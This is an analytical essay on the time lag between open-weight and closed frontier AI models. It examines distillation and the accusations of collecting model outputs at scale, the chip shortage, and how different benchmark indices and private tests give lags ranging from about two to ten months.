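A breakthrough shows competitors which line of research is worth funding, even if its inventor publishes few details. Epoch AI's best example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold with only a general idea of how AlphaFold 2 worked. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the compute.

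Reasoning models followed the same pattern. Several companies released their own within months of o1, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, it weakens the argument that knowing something is possible helps poorer companies more than rich ones, since Anthropic is one of the richest AI companies. A company with spare chips can test an idea the day it hears about it. A follower that knew exactly what to do would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

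Researchers who change employers take detailed knowledge with them. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral AI, for example, but higher salaries draw people to the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Staff moves probably help the leaders at least as much as the followers, though there is no good estimate of how many months they save either group.

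### What distillation can save

Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps followers, because a weaker model can learn from a stronger one's answers but the strongest model has no better model to learn from. Strictly, distillation means training a model to match another model's probabilities, as Alibaba did with its small Qwen3 models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name for training on a closed model's finished answers.

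Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less compute, which makes it the most convincing of the explanations it considers. The evidence is patchy:

- When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It was a hundredfold or more on a set of mathematics problems.
- The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so its own contribution was smaller than that.
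- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

The amount of data needed is small. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 came to around 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion it used to train V3.

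Distillation has limits. A much smaller model cannot absorb all of its teacher's knowledge, as the distilled versions of R1 showed on science questions. Closed-model companies can also withhold their best model. And a model built for multi-step tasks, such as fixing software, needs to learn from its own attempts as well as from examples. Epoch AI therefore doubts that distillation alone makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

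*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and calls the effect oversold. It argues that training on a stronger model's answers is a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access to those answers would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

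Losing access to closed models may set open-weight developers back only temporarily, partly because open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers for distillation. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects this trend to continue. But an open teacher cannot pass on abilities that no open-weight model has yet, so the loss would hurt the best open-weight developers more than the ones behind them.

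### What the closed companies allege

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid competitors to train on their models' answers, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers, described in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

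The last column below converts exchanges into tokens to make them easier to compare with training data. It assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure that Lambert suggested and Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

| Accused company | What the requests focused on | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reasoning, grading of answers | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | tool use, coding, computer use | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
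| MiniMax | coding by agents, tool use | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

The amounts differ almost two-hundredfold. DeepSeek's is less than half of what it took to distil R1 into the small models, so copied answers alone could hardly account for much of DeepSeek's progress. Token counts may understate the value of DeepSeek's data, though, because some of the requests had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a grade is short. The amounts for MiniMax and Alibaba are large enough to matter. Lambert thought 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

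As some grounds for naming the companies, Anthropic says that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. Still, the account is specific, and a company would have little reason to collect millions of answers if it saw no use in them.

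The grey market makes it harder to tell who collected a model's answers. Uren describes resellers who give Chinese customers access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some of these resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers, so a company could train on Claude's answers without running any fraudulent accounts itself. Many of the people behind such accounts are students, programmers and hobbyists.

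In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless. They said there was no evidence for it and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

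The reply is fair about Fable's public availability in July, because two weeks is too short to pre-train a large model. It does not rule out a short final round of training on Fable's answers, or earlier use of other Claude models. Anthropic was restoring access to Fable on 1 July after a period of US export controls, which suggests that some customers had used it before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious than the White House. He said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

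At the end of September OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of being behind a "core cluster" of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI published no evidence for the link to Moonshot, citing security. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so it can explain little of K3's performance.

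The US government made the broadest claim in September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

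None of these accounts measures how much of the catch-up is due to distillation. Counting exchanges shows how much text a company may have collected, but not how much that text improved its model. Measuring that would require training the same model twice with equal compute, once with the closed model's answers and once without. Only the accused companies have the data and code to do this for their own models.

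The length of the lag is not enough to work out how much distillation helps followers catch up, because similar lags can arise with or without it. Suppose followers can match a frontier model once the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of r = 11.4. If the requirement falls 32-fold a year and there is no distillation, the lag is 8.4 months. If it falls threefold a year and distillation provides a one-off fivefold saving, the lag is nine months. Cutting off access to closed models would lengthen the lag to 27 months in the second case but would not change it in the first.

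### Training aimed at benchmarks

Developers know which public tests people will use to judge their models, so they can choose training data that resembles those tests or keep adjusting a model until its scores improve. Followers have more reason to do this, because matching a famous closed model's headline score is good publicity for a less well-known company. Distillation can add to the problem if a developer asks the stronger model mainly for the kinds of answers that score well on those tests.

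Closed companies also tune their models to public tests, so this tuning shortens the lag only to the extent that open-weight developers do more of it. The longer lags on private tests in early 2026 suggest that they do.

### The shortage of chips

US export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own production is far smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and expects that lead to shrink to 11-fold by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power produced of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

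*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and projected about 141,000 by early 2028.

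Horinger is nevertheless big enough to train a model like GPT-5. At full speed its chips perform about 8 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second, half of Epoch AI's figure for 8-bit operations. At 30% of that speed, a training run of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a month. This optimistically assumes that one developer had the whole site and that Huawei's chips worked together smoothly. But it suggests that the chip shortage limits any single training run less than it limits developers' other uses of chips, above all running experiments and serving customers.

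Chinese developers also get compute from smuggled chips and remote access to hardware abroad, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). US export policy could also change how much compute they have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States allowed three million of Nvidia's H200 chips into China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

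In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American developers had not changed much, and thought it unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It may well widen. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

In the simple model, doubling r would add only two or three months to the lag if g is between 16 and 60. The true effect could be larger, because a company short of chips runs fewer experiments and so also finds or adapts better methods more slowly, which would lower g.

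### Private data and training environments

Papers and weights reveal much about how a company built its model, but not the data it used. The missing data matters more now that so much training is reinforcement learning. To learn office work or software engineering this way, a model needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to grade the results. Building them takes skilled people and money, and a closed company can keep them private indefinitely.

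How much this holds followers back is uncertain. Interconnected argues that supplying training data is a business with low margins and few barriers to entry, so Chinese suppliers will meet the demand as American ones have. It adds that large Chinese companies have private data as good as anyone's, such as ByteDance's videos. Closed models can also help build the missing environments. Anthropic says some distillation campaigns aim to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning instead of answers to copy. But a task is of little use without a reliable way to grade it, and long pieces of work with no single correct result are hard to grade reliably.

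### A faster frontier and AI-assisted research

When the frontier speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months becomes a larger gap in ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A six-month lag is worth 4 points if the frontier gains 8 points a year, and 8 points if it gains 16. Open-weight developers therefore had to almost double their own pace to stay six months behind.

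Followers may soon have to speed up again, because closed companies increasingly use AI to do their research. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from this as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. By November there was stronger evidence from the independent evaluator METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

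Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version. According to the website Globaia, METR itself thinks the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The finding also concerns only one company, so it does not show that the whole closed frontier has accelerated.

Suppose, though, that open-weight models started six months behind and kept their old pace while closed models began to improve twice as fast. After a year, closed models would have made 24 months of progress at the old rate, and open-weight models 12. The gap in ability would have tripled, from 6 months of progress at the old rate to 18. The backward-looking lag would have grown only from six months to nine, because closed models would have passed the open-weight models' new level three months into the year.

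Followers can use AI in their own research too, including the closed models that are on sale. But they lack the unreleased models and the chips to run enough copies of them. Running AI at this scale is becoming expensive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was roughly doubling each month. If research comes to depend on running AI at that scale, the same shortage of chips will slow followers both in training their models and in working out how to improve them.

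## January to June 2026: public benchmark indices give two to six months

For the first half of 2026, analysts using public benchmark scores estimated lags ranging from two to six months. They compared mostly the same models, and their estimates differ because they used different indices and different rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

### Epoch AI's four months, day by day

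On 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed frontier models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI averages the lag of the best open-weight model over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. It counts an older closed model as matched if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of refits of the ECI to resampled scores. The resampling, called bootstrapping, draws scores at random and puts each one back, so each new dataset repeats some scores and omits others.

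The 5% rule treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is shown to be better, so doubtful cases can only shorten the estimated lag. If the open model must instead have a strictly higher central estimate, the average lag rises to six months.

The table below uses the published scores to show roughly how lenient the rule is. It repeats the daily count with central estimates only. The strict version counts from the release of the first closed model with a higher score. The tolerant version ignores closed models that lead by two points or less.

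| Days in 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI | Strict: first closed model ahead | Average lag (months) | Tolerant: first closed model ahead | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3 | 9.0 | GPT-5 | 5.2 |
| 27 January–6 April | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6.8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
| 7–19 April | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.8 |
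| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.7 | GPT-5.2 | 4.9 |
| All 148 days | | | | 7.0 | | 4.3 |

A tolerance of three points gives an average of 3.8 months, so Epoch AI's rule has about the same effect as ignoring a closed model's lead of two or three points. Requiring the open-weight model to lead by at least two points before it counts as having caught up would have an equally large effect in the other direction, raising the average to 9.8 months.

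The strict count gives a lag one month longer than Epoch AI's six months, although the same scores reproduce Epoch's score gap almost exactly, at 8.1 points. It isn't clear why, but one model's score could explain the difference. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored a point higher, it would have passed both o3 and Grok 4, and the strict average would be 6.4 months.

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came even closer, scoring 149.94 to GPT-5's 150.00. On the strict count, it was 8.0 months behind at release. Another 0.3 points would have put it ahead of both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and cut the lag to 4.6 months. It is therefore sensible to allow for some uncertainty, but requiring the open-weight model to win half of the refits would be more even-handed than requiring 5%, and would probably give a result close to the strict one.

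The score gap also supports the longer figure. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the closed frontier gained 9.4 ECI points, or about 13 a year. At that rate, a gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months. Four months is probably the shortest lag that the ECI data reasonably allow, and six or seven months is more likely.

### Whether the lag widened after 2025

Epoch AI describes its May 2026 estimate of four months as slightly more than the three months it found in October 2025. The two estimates are too close, and their methods too different, to show a real change in the lag. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with an interval that included four months, and unlike the May estimate, it excluded closed models that no open-weight model had yet matched.

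A fairer comparison applies one rule to one set of scores. Extending the daily count back through 2025, with the scores in Epoch AI's May table, gives these average lags in months:

| Period | Strict | Two-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| January–May 2026 | 7.0 | 4.3 |

On both counts, the lag was longer in early 2026 than in either half of 2025, but the timing of the increase depends on the count. On the strict count, most of the increase came in the second half of 2025, because the best open-weight score rose by less than a point after July. With the tolerance, the increase came only in 2026, because the July version of Qwen3 was close enough to o3 and Grok 4 to count as level with them.

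The ECI may somewhat overstate the increase because it has no score for several strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026. Missing open-weight models can only make the lag look longer than it is. The comparison also starts from the first half of 2025, a favorable period for open-weight models because it includes the months just after DeepSeek-R1's release. Still, the ECI gives moderate evidence that the lag grew by a month or two, and no evidence that it shrank.

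### Two to three months on the Artificial Analysis index

The shortest estimates come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Yaroslav Bulatov's page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses version 4.1 of the index, with scores from 17 June 2026. It includes only the open-weight models that scored higher than every earlier one, 23 out of 324. The lag for each is the time from the day a closed model first scored at least as high to the open-weight model's release.

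DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest lag on the page, at 2.2 months behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model in mid-June was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came 3.4 months after GPT-5.4. It scored 51, nine points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

These figures are lags on the day of release, so they are lower than daily averages. On the ECI, for example, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind when it was released and 5.7 months behind on average over the next five and a half weeks.

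A larger part of the difference comes from how the two indices rank the closed models. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026). Even if both indices rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lag on the ECI would be 5.2 months instead of 2.2, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached that level.

### How a new version of the index changes the lag

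In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index version it had used in the spring with version 4.1. The late-April scores below come from its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

| Model | Access | Score, 30 April | Score, 16 June (version 4.1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 54 | 43 | −11 |
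| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | open-weight | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 52 | 44 | −8 |

GPT-5.5's lead over the best open-weight model in the table grew from 6 points to 11 because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests and how it weighted them. DeepSeek V4 Pro also moved ahead of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before V4 Pro came out. On the April scores, V4 Pro would not have beaten every earlier open-weight model, so Bulatov's page would have left out both V4 Pro and the record lag of 2.2 months.

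Version 4.1 gives half its weight to three tests of agents: GDPval-AA v2 (office work, 20%), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work, 16%) and τ³-Bench Banking (14%). GPT-5.5's score fell less from the change than the open-weight models' scores, but the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell about as much as theirs.

That helps explain how a wide score gap can go with a short lag. The score gap depends on the newest closed models, which do well on agent tasks, while the lag depends on the first closed model to reach the open-weight model's score. If a new version of the index lowers the scores of older closed models, that first model may be a more recent one, which shortens the lag even though the leaders have moved further ahead.

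Score ceilings can also affect the measured lag. Most tests in the index give percentages, so a model close to 100% has almost nothing left to gain. In a hypothetical index that averages one easy test and one hard test, a closed model from six months ago scored 90% and 30%, and an open-weight model now scores 95% and 25%. Both average 60%, so the open-weight model has caught up with the older model on the index, though it is still behind on the hard test. Artificial Analysis removes tests once the best models score about the same on them. It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June, and GPQA Diamond in September.

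At the bottom of the scale, version 4.1 ranks old models unreliably. An early model called Solar Mini came out ahead of stronger models of its time, including Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, so Bulatov removed it by hand. The index also includes chess-style ratings, which have to be converted to a scale with fixed ends. In its November version, Artificial Analysis converts the rating on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, like this:

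share of the marks = (rating − 500) ÷ 2,000, limited to between 0 and 1

Every model rated below 500 gets zero on this test, so the index does not reflect differences between their ratings. Between the limits, a gain of 200 rating points adds 1.5 points to a model's total.

When Artificial Analysis changed its grading models in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

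In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% to make it harder for developers to train for the index. Because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, that change alone would probably make them look further behind.

For these reasons, Raschka (2026) records the index version and date with every score in his gallery of open-weight models. Using only one version excludes some older models, because Artificial Analysis doesn't retest them all. On 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total score on version 5.0. Anyone measuring a trend over several years therefore has to either combine scores from different versions or use a small number of models.

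### The forecast of zero lag on 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed that the estimated lag depends heavily on whether one uses the headline index or separate tests. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, wrote it about six months before the date in the title. Dborin measured the lag as the time since the closed frontier was at the level of the best open-weight model. On the headline index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

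Dborin didn't take this forecast very seriously. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis gave an average lag of just under five months, with an almost flat trend line. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding, but had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

An average can hide even this large an improvement in coding. A fall of 13.5 months in the lag on one of 18 benchmarks lowers the average by only 0.75 months, and an increase of 0.8 months on each of the other 17 cancels it out. Coding has more weight in the headline index, where Terminal-Bench and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, together make up 24% of version 4.1. The lag on an index isn't simply the average of the lags on its parts, but a large improvement in a heavily weighted skill will usually shorten it.

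Lambert had written in February 2026 that he expected open models to stay close behind only in coding. Developers can train on the public code on GitHub, and a program can check whether the model's code works. But he warned that public coding tests can be narrow. SWE-bench, for instance, draws heavily on a single software project, Django.

Of Dborin's two trends, the one based on the headline index is more useful to someone who wants a model for programming, while the one based on the flat average better describes ability across many subjects. But the flat average gives a nearly solved test as much weight as a difficult new one.

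The date of zero lag was fragile for another reason, which is that the trend rests on few releases. Measuring the lag every month gives plenty of points, but between releases it simply grows by a month each month, so most of the points add little information. Straight lines between pairs of models on Bulatov's page, which are cruder than Dborin's fit, show how far the date can move:

| Start of the line | End of the line | Lag reaches zero |
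|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 9.8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2.2 months | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 9.8 months | GLM-5.2, 3.4 months | March 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 7.5 months | GLM-5.2, 3.4 months | September 2027 |

The last row calculates DeepSeek-V3's lag as if GPT-4o, rather than Claude 3 Opus, had been the first closed model at its level. Moving the end of the line by less than two months, or correcting one doubtful match from 2024, changes the forecast by about half a year. A straight line would also continue below zero, meaning that open-weight models would lead by more every month, even though they would still have less compute and could no longer learn from a stronger closed model.

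On 3 December, the lag was about three months. Open-weight developers had come close to the frontier in October, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, the fourth-highest score (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The weights were not yet public, though Moonshot had promised to publish them on 4 November.

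By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the Progress Index, it had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days, or about three months. That is only slightly less than GLM-5.2's 3.4 months in June, and the two figures come from different scales. On Dborin's trend line, the lag would have fallen by more than three months between June and December.

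## January to June 2026: private tests give seven to ten months

A private benchmark is a test whose makers keep the questions secret so that developers cannot easily train on them. Studies from the first half of 2026 that relied wholly or partly on such tests found lags of eight to ten months, about twice the four-month average that Epoch AI calculated from the ECI. Two other Epoch AI comparisons, one between countries and one using photos of flat-pack furniture, gave lags of about seven months.

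### A clock for every score

In May 2026 the researchers who run WeirdML published *How far behind are open models?*, which covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Epoch AI's 2024 study has the same title but uses a different method. In the 2026 paper, the best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

The researchers divide each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measure the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was the first open-weight model to reach several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first closed model to reach 4.3 months earlier. If the same two models cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers count the pair only once. This gave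 them about 110 datapoints.

The WeirdML researchers date each lag by the release of the open-weight model that caught up. Dating it by the closed model's release would make recent lags look too short, because the only closed models from early 2026 that had been matched by May were those matched quickly. Their method confused one reader, who asked how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, when Grok 4, which had beaten it, was less than seven months older. The researchers replied that Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to match a closed-model score from about ten months earlier, though it was itself less than ten months behind.

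For example, with a threshold at every ECI point, Kimi K2.6 would have stopped two clocks on the day of its release. GPT-5 had started the 150-point clock 8.4 months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had started the 151-point clock 5.0 months earlier. Kimi K2.6's own lag that day was 5.0 months, but the two clocks average 6.7 months because the longer one reflects how far behind open-weight models had been until then. Clock times are therefore closer to a strict daily average than to the release-day lags on Bulatov's page.

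Since R1's release, the lag has grown on both public and private benchmarks. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so the researchers think the trend is probably real, though not proven. Counting only Chinese open-weight models hardly changes the results from July 2024 onward.

The mix of tests changes over time, which makes the trend less certain than the current figures. MMLU, for instance, is in the study mainly to cover the early years. For this reason, Cloutier and colleagues compare models within separate eras rather than use a single fixed set of tests.

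### Missing models and lucky scores

The method works only if each benchmark has results for the models that matter. The measured lag may be too long if a strong open-weight model went untested, or too short if a strong closed model did. The researchers therefore had to consider, for each threshold, whether an untested model would probably have crossed it first.

They gave this job to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which also wrote nearly all the code. They then overruled some of its decisions, each time accepting a datapoint that Claude had rejected. The data, code and reasons are public, so others can check these decisions, but many of the decisions are guesses about scores that don't exist. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so wrongly accepted datapoints probably overstate the lag more often than they understate it.

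Luck has a similar effect. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability by chance, and the side with more models in the test has more chances of a lucky score. Suppose five closed models and one open-weight model all have a true ability of 48%, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. There is a 58% chance that at least one closed model reaches 50%, but only a 16% chance that the open-weight model does. When a closed model crosses early by luck, the lag is measured from too early a date and comes out too long. The WeirdML researchers acknowledge this bias but did not correct for it.

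Private tests of open-weight models are also sparse. A reader pointed out that the last Chinese model whose time horizon METR had measured was a Moonshot model from November 2025. It succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 58 minutes, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2. One of the researchers agreed that a score of 40% or more would add several measurements of the lag, the shortest about five months, and said that V4 had so far shortened the lag less than expected.

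The public benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that they rely partly on scores reported by developers. Around 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, the researchers added five Chinese models by hand from public or self-reported figures, and all of the benchmark's open-weight crossings depend on these additions. Developers tend to report favourable scores, so this probably shortens the measured public lag. One independent tester ran every model in the same way for only six of the 17 benchmarks: three public (GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems) and three private (WeirdML, the reasoning test SimpleBench and METR's time horizons).

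### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's testing centre reached a similar figure with one model and much tighter control over the tests. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, a week after the model's release, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
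|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
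| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Capability score | Overall | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI built PortBench itself. In this test, the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is only semi-private because a few outside companies may have seen its questions during testing. V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, is an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

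The overall score comes from a simple form of item response theory:

chance of solving a task = logistic(capability − difficulty)

Unlike the ECI, this formula has no slopes, and CAISI applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. On the published scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 solves a task half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 should solve it 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

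According to CAISI, V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the closed frontier gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the stated uncertainty in V4's score, 28 points either way, corresponds to only about two weeks.

The choice of tests matters far more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's table, V4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. It trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 16 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but leads by an average of 0.7 points on the other six.

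CAISI's weighting increases the effect of those three tests, because it gives each domain the same weight and divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. With the nine benchmarks above, the three on which V4 did worst would make up half of the total, compared with a third if every benchmark counted equally. This weighting is defensible, since otherwise three nearly solved mathematics tests would outweigh everything CAISI measures about hacking, but a different reasonable choice would have shortened the measured lag.

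CAISI had instructions to assess "adversary AI", which raises the question of whether it picked tests that would make a Chinese model look weak. It says it committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results, which would rule out choosing them by their outcome. That is an advantage over DeepSeek's report, which features none of the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst. CAISI's benchmarks may still not represent what most people use models for.

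CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are also not directly comparable with the official ones. A reader of the WeirdML study noted that they are about six points lower for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. CAISI averages the scores across tasks, which the official method does not, so V4's 46% would probably be higher on the official scale too. The WeirdML researchers were therefore reluctant to add CAISI's result to their data. Models within CAISI's own table can still be compared fairly, because CAISI scored them all the same way.

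### Two seven-month estimates from Epoch AI

Epoch AI has separately estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. Every model at the frontier of the ECI in that period was American. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and measures how long it has been since the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. Epoch AI says this lag closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

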